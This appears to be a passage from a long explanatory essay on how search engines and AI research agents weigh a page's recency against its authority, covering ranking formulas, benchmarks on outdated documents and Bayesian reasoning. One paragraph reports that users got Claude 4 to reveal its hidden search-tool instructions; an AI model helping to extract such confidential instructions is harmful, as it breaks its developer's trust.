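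Suppose a page from today has a similarity of 0.65 to the question, and a 14-day-old page has a similarity of 0.80. The new page scores 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.755, and the older page scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, so the new page ranks higher even though it matches the question less closely.

The two-year-old company page is 52 half-lives old, so its recency bonus is practically zero. If its similarity is 0.80, it scores 0.56, and yesterday's forum post will score higher with any similarity above about 0.39. The formula has no term for authority, so it would give the post the same score if the company had published it. Beyond a few months, the formula also stops distinguishing between ages, so a review from 2022 and one from 1992 both get almost no recency bonus.

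Grofsky measured age from the newest document in the collection, which keeps the results repeatable. But in an archive with no additions since 2019, the newest page would still get the full bonus.

Grofsky tested the formula on real text, using 4,500 public records of software vulnerabilities and only five queries, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant record in the top ten. The default settings did so for two of the five queries, and a heavier weight on recency (α = 0.3) did so for three. The on-topic share of the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with the heavier weight.

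The formula couldn't raise records far enough when their wording differed too much from the query. The newest record on privilege escalation ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and the heavier weight raised it only to 104th. Only one query had its newest record among the 50 most similar, so a reranker that receives only the top 50 results would usually miss the newest record.

With five queries, one more success adds 20 percentage points, and Grofsky chose the better weight after seeing its results on those same five. On a separate collection of computer logon records, the default settings failed on both queries tried. Grofsky advises a shorter half-life for breaking news and a longer one for technical documentation, since a single fixed setting would also rank good older pages about facts that never change too low. The test measured whether the newest record appeared, not whether newer records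 are more often true.

### What outdated pages do to a model's answers

Better evidence for favouring new pages comes from experiments on the harm that old ones do. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences whose facts had changed. They used these sentences to build 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated answer. They tested only openly available models (Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on a sample of 10,000 questions. Their prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

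In one comparison, each model received a passage with the current answer and two passages that were on the topic but didn't help. Ouyang and colleagues then added one outdated passage, with the passages in order of relevance:

| Model | Correct without the outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
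| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model said it was unsure. *HoH* reports that outdated information cut performance by at least 20% even when the models also had the current passage. That figure is for a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The largest model's plain accuracy fell less, by about 12 percentage points. Passage order also mattered. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell by only about 10 points when the newest passage came first, but Qwen did much worse in that order and did best when the newest passage came last.

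When the models received an outdated passage and no current one, they often gave the old answer confidently. When they received neither, they more often replied that they didn't know, so an outdated page could be worse than no page. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour newer documents, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

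These models were small or ageing even in 2025, but old documents can also mislead newer ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, such as official guidance that stopped recommending a treatment. They gave models a single outdated document and counted how often the model then abandoned an answer it had got right without the document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. This is a harsher test than *HoH*, because the model sees no current document to compare with the old one. When the document was up to date, the open models in the study followed it 97–100% of the time.

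They also tested a date-aware reranker on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated documents.

Agents that search for themselves do better. Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, and with search the models answered 86–95% of direct questions correctly. Across all question types, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of this gap, but a follow-up test suggests that reading the page matters. In that test, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt.

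More searching doesn't always make answers to medical questions more accurate. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two sets of research tools. Its accuracy on current medical guidance rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set and fell to 76.6% with the other.

This evidence shows that old pages cause errors, but it doesn't show that newer pages should be believed. *HoH* counts the later Wikipedia sentence as correct, and Ahmed and colleagues included only reversals they had verified. Because both tests always treat the newer claim as correct, neither can detect a false update.

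### Copies, rumours and old text with a new date

On the open web, the newest page is often not the best informed. It may be a copy of an older page. For example, a 2024 profile republished today has a new date but still names the former chief executive. The newest page may also be an unchecked rumour, or an old article with only its date changed. An agent that assumes newer pages are more reliable would favour all of these. A later author can know everything an earlier one knew, but many never check the earlier work.

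Defenders reply that recency should decide only between otherwise comparable sources. They would follow this week's newspaper over last year's, or a 2026 review over one from 2022, but would not let a rumour replace either. *Lex posterior* has the same limit. Grofsky's formula lacks it because it gives its bonus to every new page, but an engineer could apply the formula separately to official pages, newspapers and forums.

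This reply makes the position much more sensible, but also brings it close to the rule that a checked claim stands until a source of similar authority replaces it. The two sides still disagree about how similar the sources' authority must be. A defender of recency could say that the newer author need only be in a position to know. An employee who gives her name and describes yesterday's staff meeting has far less authority than the company's website, but she may be a better source on what happened at the meeting.

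A newer page is also easier to trust if it explains why the older one differs. If the newer page says an official has resigned, for example, that implies she once held the job, which is why the older page lists her. A blogger who writes that a drug doesn't work, without mentioning the review that found it did, may not have read the review.

### What the rule recommends in the two cases

Under the simplest form of the rule, the agent believes the forum post, which in the earlier example led to 40 false updates in a hundred cases. The more careful form doesn't decide between the forum user and the company, because they are not comparable sources. The agent therefore has to look for a newer source of similar standing to the company, as it would under the rule about authority. That search would probably have been enough in PayPal's case, where the change was five months old.

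For the drug, the crude rule is dangerous. With Grofsky's default settings, a week-old blog post outranks the 2022 review unless the review's similarity is at least 0.3 higher. Under the careful form, the agent keeps the review and looks for newer evidence of the same standing. It may find some, because official advice on drugs changes. Ahmed and colleagues cite beta-blockers, which doctors once prescribed routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, until later guidance withdrew or narrowed the advice. An agent that found both sets of guidance should follow the later one.

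## The case for letting the question decide

Someone who wants today's exchange rate needs a page from today, but someone who asks when the First World War ended can use any sound history book. People who would let the question decide therefore want the agent to estimate how fast the answer changes and count a page's age against it accordingly, rather than always putting recency or authority first.

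This explains why the resignation and the blog post seem like such different cases. Chief executives change fairly often, so a forum post about a resignation is a good reason to look for news reports. The 2022 review is still nearly as reliable as when it was published, so the blog post's later date isn't enough to outweigh it without new evidence.

How quickly an answer goes out of date depends on the exact question, not only on its topic. A drug's effect on blood pressure may stay the same for as long as the drug is made, but its price changes every few months, and a regulator can withdraw it in a day. Some questions also ask about a particular time. If someone asks who ran a company in 2019, a page from 2019 is probably better evidence than one from last week.

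An agent can't judge whether an author is right from how fast a fact changes. For a fast-changing fact it should look for recent pages, but it still has to choose among them, and authority matters as much in that choice as anywhere else.

### How search engines came to this view

Google's engineers found in the 2000s that changing the ranking formula to show more new pages often made the results worse. A team under Amit Singhal instead built a model that estimates when searchers want new information, and called it "query deserves freshness". According to a newspaper report that tedster (2007) quoted on a webmaster forum, the model checks whether a topic is "hot". If news sites and blogs are publishing a lot about it, searchers probably want current pages. Singhal thought Google's own stream of searches was an even better sign of a hot topic.

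In Google's *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011), Singhal described three kinds of search that call for fresh pages: hot topics, recurring events such as elections, and subjects with frequent updates, such as camera reviews. A tomato sauce recipe can still be useful after a few years, while a football score may be too old after a week. The 2011 ranking change altered at least one result in about 35% of searches, but an average user would have noticed a difference in only 6–10%.

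Google still lists freshness systems in its guide to how Search ranks pages. A search for "earthquake" usually brings up advice on preparing for one, but just after an earthquake it may bring up news. The guide has a separate heading for the systems that promote reliable pages.

*Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (2010), by Anlei Dong and colleagues at Yahoo, describes a detector that identifies time-sensitive searches and a ranker, trained on such searches, that orders their results. All other searches go to the ordinary ranker, so the new ranker's mistakes can't affect their results.

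Dong, Chang and colleagues (2014), in *Incorporating recency in network search using machine learning*, a patent that Yahoo filed in 2009, explain the detector. It builds simple statistical models of the words that people use in the current period, and similar models for earlier periods. It then measures how much better a search fits the current models than the earlier ones:

score = fit with the current period − fit with earlier periods

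If the score passes a threshold, the detector treats the search as time-sensitive. Suppose one search in a million normally mentions a certain company, and today fifty in a million do. The company's name now fits today's searches much better than last month's, so the ranker for time-sensitive searches is used.

Yahoo trained that ranker on results graded by human judges. *Session Based Click Features for Recency Ranking*, by Inagaki, Sadagopan and colleagues, describes the grading. The judges first rated each page as perfect, excellent, good, fair or bad without regard to its date, based partly on the standing of the site. They then took off one grade if the page was somewhat outdated and two if it was totally outdated. A perfect page that was totally outdated would therefore end up as good, still ahead of a new page that was only fair. This limited how much age could count against a page,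 even for the searches where freshness mattered most.

New pages also had few links and clicks for the ranker to use, so Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Time is of the Essence*, used Twitter data instead. They gave each Twitter user an authority score with a formula like PageRank, using followers in place of links, and then credited a web page with the authority of the users who shared it. In five hours one day in September 2009, Twitter users posted about 1.07 million web addresses. To filter out junk, the team dropped any address that the same user had posted more than twice and any that only one user had posted, which left 5.9% of them. This method can give a new page some authority within hours, but that authority is among Twitter users and may have little to do with expertise.

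Time-sensitive searches are a small minority. Breaking news accounts for 1–2% of a search engine's traffic by one estimate from that period, and recurring events for 5–6% by the Yahoo estimate mentioned earlier. Most searches therefore don't need a ranker that favours new pages. These figures are more than fifteen years old, though, and people may ask research agents about current events more often than they asked search engines.

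### Adding fresh results in proportion to the need

A yes-or-no detector does badly when people type the same words for different reasons. When Michael Jackson died on 25 June 2009, many people who searched for his name wanted the news, but others still wanted his biography or a list of his albums. In *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2011), Styskin, Romanenko and colleagues at the Russian search engine Yandex therefore estimated the probability that a searcher wants fresh pages and mixed the results accordingly.

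They asked assessors to label 4,000 searches, on the day people made them, with the probability that the searcher wanted news. A search about an event that had just happened, such as a flood in Thailand, got 0.95. "Oscar" on the day of the ceremony got 0.75, because some people would want general information about the prize. "Britney Spears" got 0.25 on an ordinary day, because a fan might always be looking for news. Searches with no chance of this got 0. A model trained on these labels then estimated the probability for each search from about 30 signals, such as how well its words matched recent news.

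Yandex counted a page as fresh for three days after its creation or last update, because interest in new events lasted about three days on average. The software then chose the order of results that gave the highest total for this formula:

value = Σ 0.85^*r* × Σ P(*t*) × (1 − R₁(*t*)) × … × (1 − R*ᵣ*₋₁(*t*)) × R*ᵣ*(*t*)

The first sum runs over the positions *r* on the results page, and 0.85^*r* discounts lower positions because some searchers give up before they reach them. The second sum runs over the two needs *t*, one for fresh pages and one for pages of any age. P(*t*) is the probability that the searcher has that need, and R*ᵣ*(*t*) is the chance that the page in position *r* satisfies it. The terms between them give the chance that nothing higher up has satisfied it. These terms make a second biography add less than the first, because most people who wanted one have stopped looking.

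Suppose there are three pages about Jackson. The biography satisfies 50% of the people who will take a page of any age, the album list satisfies 40%, and today's news story satisfies 10%. The news story also satisfies 50% of the people who want something fresh, and the two old pages satisfy none of them. The software fills one position at a time with whichever page adds the most:

| Probability that the searcher wants fresh pages | First | Second | Third |
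|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Biography | Album list | News story |
| 0.25 | Biography | News story | Album list |
| 0.75 | News story | Biography | Album list |

In the middle row, the biography comes first because it adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, compared with 0.2 for the news story. The biography then satisfies half of those who wanted a page of any age, so the album list adds only 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15. The news story adds 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.16, and narrowly takes second place. Even a modest chance that someone wants news is enough to put a fresh page near the top.

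Styskin and colleagues tried the method on Yandex's users for 13 days in March 2011, with about 10 million searches in each group. The share of searches that ended without a click fell from 33.65% to 32.77%, and the share with a click on the top result rose from 44.22% to 45.31%. The gains are small, but the method changes little for the many searches that don't need fresh pages. In separate tests on labelled searches, it helped most when the probability was between 0.3 and 0.8, where a yes-or-no answer would often have been wrong. Errors in the probability did little damage unless they were large.

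Clicks show what searchers wanted to read, and people click on false rumours too. A search engine can also show several pages and let the reader choose, while a research agent has to give an answer. The same approach can still guide how the agent divides its search. If it puts the chance of a recent change at 25%, it can spend part of its search on recent pages without assuming that they are right.

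### Rerankers that miss the current page

Most research agents don't have Yandex's data on millions of searches. Many rely on a reranker to put the best pages first, which must use dates for some questions and ignore them for others. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 rerankers handle facts that change.

The researchers started with Wikidata, a database that records when facts begin and stop being true, such as which team a footballer plays for. For each fact that had changed since 2020, they looked up old and new versions of the matching Wikipedia article. They then wrote 3,658 questions that explicitly ask for the latest answer ("Who is the most recent person to lead…") and another 3,658 that imply it through the present tense. Each question came with 51 dated passages, only one of which gave the current answer. The other 50 were either outdated or current but unhelpful,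 and a small model had chosen them for their close resemblance to the question. In a check of 200 questions, the majority view of three human judges matched the dataset's answer 98.5% of the time.

An and colleagues scored the rerankers by mean average precision. Each question had one right passage, so the score is the average of 100 divided by that passage's rank. A reranker that always put the right passage first would score 100, one that always put it second would score 50, and a random order would score about 9. On questions that explicitly asked for the latest answer, the rerankers scored between 24.0 and 66.3. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker-8B, dropped to 58.5 when the questions only implied this, although any human reader would have understood them the same way.

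When rerankers placed a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was usually outdated. Outdated passages accounted for 84% to 98% of such errors, depending on the reranker, and An and colleagues conclude that rerankers are strongly biased towards older text. However, this share depends heavily on how many of the wrong passages in the pool were outdated. If 45 of the 50 were, a reranker that ordered passages at random would get about 90%. *FRESCO* doesn't report how many were outdated, but the proportion was probably high, because the current version of an article can supply only as many unhelpful passages as it has other sections, while the outdated ones came from both older versions and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

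A reranker that ignored dates would also fail this test, even with no preference for old text. If five versions of an article name five different coaches in nearly the same words, such a reranker has a one-in-five chance of putting the current one first. The low scores are therefore better evidence that rerankers ignore dates than that they favor old pages. The effect on an agent is similar either way, because outdated passages rank near the top. But the right passage is often close behind. A reranker built on GPT-4o scored only 49.5, yet it put the right passage in the top five 98.9% of the time, so an agent that read five passages and compared their dates could still find the right one.

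### A fixed bonus or a better instruction

The obvious repair is a recency prior like the half-life formula described earlier. An and colleagues tested one called TempRALM, which Gade and colleagues published in 2025 and which measures a passage's age from the date of the question. They compared its bonus with other methods on *FRESCO* and on a set of ordinary questions whose answers don't change, using Qwen3-Reranker-8B each time:

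| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker with its usual instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM's fixed bonus | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Reranker retrained on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| A tuned instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

The fixed bonus for recent passages helped a great deal with changing facts but did even more harm with stable ones. The tuned instruction did almost as well on changing facts without hurting the stable ones. Both methods favour recent passages, but the bonus is the same for every question, while the reranker can apply the instruction where it makes sense.

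To find good instructions, An and colleagues began with one that asked only for relevant passages. A language model examined the reranker's mistakes, described what had gone wrong, and wrote new versions. After each of ten rounds, they kept at most four instructions, and only those that no other instruction beat on both questions about changing facts and questions about stable ones. The instruction that did best on changing facts scored 79.2 on those and 59.4 on stable ones. The one that did best on stable facts scored 68.9 on changing facts and 62.3 on stable ones. An engineer can choose between them according to what users ask.

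The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from the fixed bonus. The stable questions came from a set without dates, so An and colleagues assigned each question and passage a random date. A bonus based on random dates can only add noise. On the real web, a newer page about a stable fact may be slightly better or worse than an older one. The experiment still shows that a reranker shouldn't give dates the same weight for every question.

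Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Re³*, let a system learn the weight from examples. It gives every page one score for how well its meaning matches the question and another that also takes account of dates, then combines them:

final score = *g* × meaning score + (1 − *g*) × time score

Here *g*, which the paper calls a gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the system adjusts during training. Cao and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions. One asks about a stated time, such as where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1935. Another asks for the newest of several versions of a sentence, and the third asks for the latest weather forecast for a given place and day, so that both dates matter. The figures show how often the right page came first:

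| Method | Stated time | Newest version | Weather forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 70.5% | 38.0% | 10.9% |
| TempRALM | 91.5% | 60.0% | 45.5% |
| *Re³* with both scores weighted equally | 91.7% | 36.4% | 26.8% |
| *Re³* with the learned gate | 92.0% | 64.9% | 74.2% |

The gate made little difference on questions that stated a time but a large difference on the others. TempRALM did better in one respect, putting the right page in the top five for 85.7% of questions about the newest version, against 76.8% for *Re³*.

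Cao and colleagues say that the gate adapts to each question, but their formula has only one learned number and no term that depends on the question. If the formula is taken literally, their results show that a well-chosen weight beats an equal one. None of the three test sets includes questions about stable facts with misleading dates, so *FRESCO* better tests whether a system can ignore recency when it should.

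### How fast different facts change

To use any of this, an agent needs to know roughly how long different kinds of facts last, and researchers have measured a few of them. Shojania and colleagues (2007) used survival analysis to study how soon new evidence called for an update to 100 systematic reviews. The evidence could be a large change in the measured effect, a newly discovered harm or a better treatment. Half of the reviews needed an update within 5.5 years and 23% within two years, while 7% were already out of date when they were published. Reviews of heart disease went out of date faster than others.

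Medical guidelines last about as long. Shekelle and colleagues (2001) examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency and estimated that half would be outdated after 5.8 years. Martínez García and colleagues (2014) found that about one in five recommendations in Spanish guidelines were out of date after three years.

If one chief executive in eight leaves each year, half will have left after a little over five years, so a company's page seems to go out of date about as fast as a systematic review. Once the chief executive leaves, the page's answer is wrong, but when a review of a drug needs an update, the drug usually still works, and the new evidence concerns how well it works, whom it harms or what works better.

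Poynard and colleagues (2002) came closer to measuring how long conclusions last. They asked experts to judge 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from papers published between 1945 and 1999. The experts considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and the team estimated that half of such conclusions would survive for 45 years. This estimate comes from one branch of medicine, but it is probably a better guide than 5.5 years when the question is only whether a drug works. The answer to whether the drug is the *best* treatment is likely to change sooner.

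### What developers tell their models

AI developers have turned the same idea into instructions. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and in versions from around the start of 2026 it directed Claude to search before answering questions about deaths, elections and major incidents, or about who currently holds a position, such as a company's chief executive.

Anthropic's published text left out the longer instructions for the search tool. Users got Claude 4 to reveal a version of these in May 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison discussed it on his blog. The instructions sorted questions by how fast their answers change. Claude was to answer from memory if the answer never changes, as with Pythagoras's theorem. For figures that change yearly or more slowly, such as a city's population, it was to answer first and then offer to search. For anything that changes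 daily or monthly, such as an exchange rate, it was to search immediately.

Google once used a number for this instead of categories. According to its documentation for Gemini 1.5, a model released in 2024, dynamic retrieval scored each request from 0 to 1 on how much a search would help, and searched only if the score passed a threshold that the developer could set. In Google's examples, a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13, and a question about who won the latest Formula 1 race scored 0.97. Yandex did something similar in 2011, but Google's score decided whether to search at all.

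Anthropic's two sets of instructions are slightly inconsistent. Chief executives usually stay for years, so a rule based only on the rate of change would let Claude answer from memory and offer to check. The published instructions require a search anyway. That makes sense, because the answer can become completely wrong in a day and a search takes little effort. A city's population changes slowly, so last year's figure is still nearly right. An agent should consider both how often an answer changes and how wrong an old answer could be.

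### When a stable fact has just changed

An agent that classifies a question before it searches can rely only on past experience. NATO went just over three years without a new member before Finland joined in 2023, so its membership seemed to change slowly. An agent that therefore answered from memory how many members NATO had would have been wrong on the day Finland joined, with no reason to suspect it. The longer a fact has been stable, the less likely such an agent is to check whether it has changed.

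Google and Yahoo don't rely on past rates alone. They also detect sudden bursts of news and searches, so they can treat "Michael Jackson" as an ordinary search one day and an urgent one the next. This works well for famous people and large events. But if the chief executive of a small company resigns and only one forum user mentions it, there is no burst to detect. Most research agents also can't see what other people are searching for. They see only the search engine's results, which may not reflect a burst.

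An agent can instead run one quick search for recent news on every question and use the results to revise its estimate of how stable the fact is. If a search about the drug turns up a regulator's warning from yesterday, the agent should start treating the drug's safety as fast-changing. As a similar safeguard, the Yandex method gives fresh pages some room whenever there is a real chance that a searcher wants them. One extra search adds little time when the agent already makes dozens, but the delay matters more for a chatbot that has to reply in a second or two.

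This safeguard gives the newest pages more influence, including the false ones. Anyone who wants an agent to doubt a settled fact could publish many posts claiming that the fact has changed. The agent should treat a recent report as a reason to look further, and the more stable a fact has been, the stronger the evidence it should require before accepting a change. A single forum post may be enough to make it search for news of a resignation, but even twenty blog posts shouldn't persuade it that a drug has stopped working.

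The extra search may also find nothing. The agent then has an old official page, a new forum post and a question whose answer could easily have changed. It should take the post seriously, but how much weight the post deserves depends on how often such posts are right, as well as on the rate of change.

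## The case for weighing both by probability

An old page and a new report are evidence about different things. The older the company's page is, the more likely it is that the chief executive has since left. The forum's track record affects how much a post there should change anyone's mind. People who favour probability therefore turn recency and authority each into a number and multiply them, and see no need to rank one above the other.

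### From the age of a page to the odds of a change

Leave the forum post aside for a moment. Suppose a fact changes on average λ times a year, and the chance of a change is the same every day. The chance that it has stayed the same then shrinks by a constant factor each year. After *t* years, the chance that it has changed is

*c* = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

where exp(−λ*t*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −λ*t*.

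To bring in the post, the agent needs odds and a likelihood ratio. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25% chance means odds of one to three, or 0.33. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. According to a form of Bayes' theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies to evidence in trials, multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. For the two pages, this becomes:

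odds that the new claim is right = *c*/(1 − *c*) × likelihood ratio

Companies change chief executives roughly once every seven years. Those who left listed companies in 2025 had served 7.1 years on average, according to the *Global CEO Turnover Index* from the executive recruiter Russell Reynolds Associates. That year, 59 of the S&P 500 companies lost their chief executive, which is close to the rate of one in eight a year used earlier.

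The likelihood ratio is harder to find, so take an invented one. Suppose an agent would come across a post like this in 50 of 100 cases where the chief executive has gone, and in 10 of 100 where she hasn't. The ratio is then 5. For a two-year-old page, *c* is 1 − exp(−2/7), or 0.25. The odds are 0.33 × 5 = 1.65, so there is a 62% chance that the post is right. Other ages give very different results:

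| Age of the company's page | Chance that she has left, ignoring the post | Chance after reading the post | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 6% | 84 |
| 6 months | 7% | 27% | 14 |
| 2 years | 25% | 62% | 3 |
| 5 years | 51% | 84% | 1 |

The same forum post is probably right when the company's page is two years old and almost certainly wrong when the page is a month old. A fixed preference for authority or for recency would treat the two cases alike. The agent should measure a page's age from when somebody last checked it, so a two-year-old page that an editor reviewed last month belongs in the top row.

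For a ten-year-old page, the formula gives a 76% chance that the chief executive has left, before anyone reports it. Legal scholars argue about a similar puzzle, in which a bus hits a colour-blind woman in a town where one company, Blue Bus, owns 80% of the buses. There is an 80% chance that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her, yet most people feel that this figure alone shouldn't win her a lawsuit against the company. The puzzle is less troubling for a research agent, because the 76% figure is a good reason to distrust the page, but the agent still has to search to find out who replaced the chief executive.

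### What the simple formula assumes

The formula assumes that a chief executive is equally likely to leave in any year. *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), by Spencer Stuart, another recruitment firm, gives an average tenure of 8.5 years and reports that nearly 40% of the American chief executives who left in 2025 had served less than five years. A constant departure rate with that average would predict 44%, so the assumption is rough but usable. An agent with more specific information, such as an announced retirement date, should use that instead.

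It also assumes the post means that the chief executive has left since the page went up. If the post says she resigned yesterday, the age of the page hardly matters, because the chance of a resignation on any one day is about 1 in 2,600 whether the page is a month or two years old. Such a post can still be convincing, because false resignation announcements about a given company on a given day are also rare. If forum users always reported a real resignation and falsely announced one at this company once every seven years, a new announcement would have an even chance of being true.

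The assumption that matters most for the drug is that the old page was right when somebody wrote it. To drop it, let *r* be the probability that the page was right at the start. The chance that its claim still holds is then *r*(1 − *c*), and the formula becomes:

odds that the old claim is false = [1 − *r*(1 − *c*)] / [*r*(1 − *c*)] × likelihood ratio

If company pages are right 98% of the time when they are posted, the chance that the chief executive has left rises only from 62% to 64%. This ignores the small chance that a wrong page has since become right.

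A drug's effect almost never changes, so *c* is close to zero and nearly all the doubt comes from *r*. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 careful reviews were right, and bloggers contradicted ten of the right ones and four of the five wrong ones. A blogger was therefore 7.6 times more likely to contradict a wrong review than a right one. The odds that the review is wrong go from 5/95 to 5/95 × 7.6 = 0.4, which is a probability of 29%. The blog post is stronger evidence than the forum post, whose ratio was only 5, but the review is still probably right because it started with only a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 25% for the old page that the forum post contradicted.

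An old claim and the new one that contradicts it can also both be false. For example, a post that names someone's successor may be right that the person has left but wrong about the replacement. This can't happen if the post says only that the person has left, because either they have or they haven't.

### Copies

If three forum users independently report the resignation, the agent can multiply their likelihood ratios. The combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which makes the claim 60% likely even when a month-old page contradicts it. If two of the users merely repeated the first, the ratio is still 5 and the probability is still 6%.

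Courts have made this mistake. In 1964 the police in Los Angeles arrested a couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, for robbery because they matched an unusual description. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the probabilities of six features, such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because the features aren't independent. A man with a beard is more likely than other men to have a moustache.

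On the web, copying can make one mistake look like a consensus. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and reports of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many sources. Repetition can mislead language models too. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeating a claim from a low-credibility source can reverse which source a model prefers.

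### What a long search turns up

A research agent may read 50 pages for one question. If each has a 2% chance of falsely reporting that the chief executive has left, the chance that none does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The agent therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one false report even if the chief executive is still in the job, so finding one is weak evidence of a departure. Even if a real resignation would certainly have produced a report, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. That raises the probability that the chief executive has left from 25%, the estimate based on the two-year-old page, to only 34%.

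The agent can do better by counting the pages that don't mention a resignation too. Suppose each page would have a 10% chance of reporting a real one. If the chief executive has left, about five of the 50 pages should mention it, and if she hasn't, about one should. Here is how the count changes the evidence:

| Pages out of 50 that report a resignation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
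| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 68 |

A single report among 50 pages is now evidence against a resignation, because more pages would probably mention a real one. This holds only if the pages are independent and were written or updated after the supposed event. If the resignation supposedly happened yesterday, most pages about the company will predate it, and the agent should leave those out of the count.

Lawyers have had a version of this argument about DNA. In 2008 the police matched John Puckett to a murder from 1972 by searching a database of 338,000 genetic profiles. An expert testified that Puckett's profile would occur in about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men. An expert for the defence multiplied that figure by the size of the database and got about one in three, the chance that a search like this would match some innocent person. The statistician Peter Donnelly and the lawyer Richard Friedman objected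 to this kind of correction because the search had also shown that no one else in the database matched, which makes the case against the one who did slightly stronger.

The objection doesn't apply to the forum post. Each profile in the database tests a different suspect, so every failure to match rules out a rival. The agent's 50 pages all test the same claim about the same woman, and a page that should have mentioned her resignation but didn't makes the resignation less likely. The evidence is even weaker in the drug case. Thousands of people blog about health, and a search for the drug's name plus "doesn't work" will find a critic of almost any treatment. Finding a critic this way gives the agent almost no information unless the critic has new evidence.

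### What an unchanged page shows

If the company would normally have updated its page by now, a page that still names the same chief executive is evidence that she hasn't left. Let *u* be the chance that the company would have changed the page by today if she had left. An unchanged page then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *u*. If *u* is 0.9, the agent multiplies the odds that she has left by 0.1, and the 62% from the two-year-old page falls to 14%.

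The agent has to estimate *u* for the change that the post describes. A company that takes a week to edit its website will almost certainly have removed someone who left last year, but not someone who left yesterday. *u* is zero for a dated press release, which nobody edits after publication.

*U* can be measured from a site's record. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tracked how 12 websites listed Manhattan restaurants as they opened and closed. They measured each site's *coverage*, the share of real changes it ever picks up, and its *freshness*, the share of those it picks up within a given time. Multiplying the two gives *u*. MenuPages had a coverage of 66% and picked up 85% of those changes by the researchers' next weekly visit, so *u* was 0.56. If someone reported that a restaurant had closed that week and MenuPages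 still listed it, the odds of a closure would fall by more than half. If DiningGuide still listed it, the odds would fall by only 1%, because its coverage and freshness were both 10%.

### How sure the agent should be before it changes its answer

A 62% chance that the chief executive has gone doesn't yet settle what the agent should answer. Let *S* be the harm of a stale answer, *F* the harm of a false update, and *p* the probability that the new claim is right. Keeping the old answer costs *p* × *S* on average, because it is wrong whenever the new claim is right. Changing it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. The agent should change its answer when this second cost is lower, which happens when

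*p*/(1 − *p*) > *F*/*S*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives courts' standards of proof in the same way. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when guilt is more than 90% likely. In a civil case where both errors are equally bad, a probability over 50% is enough.

In the chief executive example, the two errors are about equally bad, so a 62% probability is enough to change the answer if the agent has to choose now. If the user plans to publish the news, reporting a change that didn't happen might be twice as harmful as giving an outdated name. The threshold then rises from about 50% to 67%, so the agent should keep the old name.

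Now suppose that wrongly telling a patient that a working drug is useless would do nine times as much harm as wrongly telling them that a useless one works. The blogger would have to be more than 90% likely to be right, which takes a likelihood ratio above 171 if the review has a 5% chance of being wrong to begin with. But if the blogger warns that the drug is dangerous, and missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is only 10%, and a claim with a 29% chance of being right easily passes it. So the same blog might justify a caution about safety when it couldn't justify a claim that the drug has no effect.

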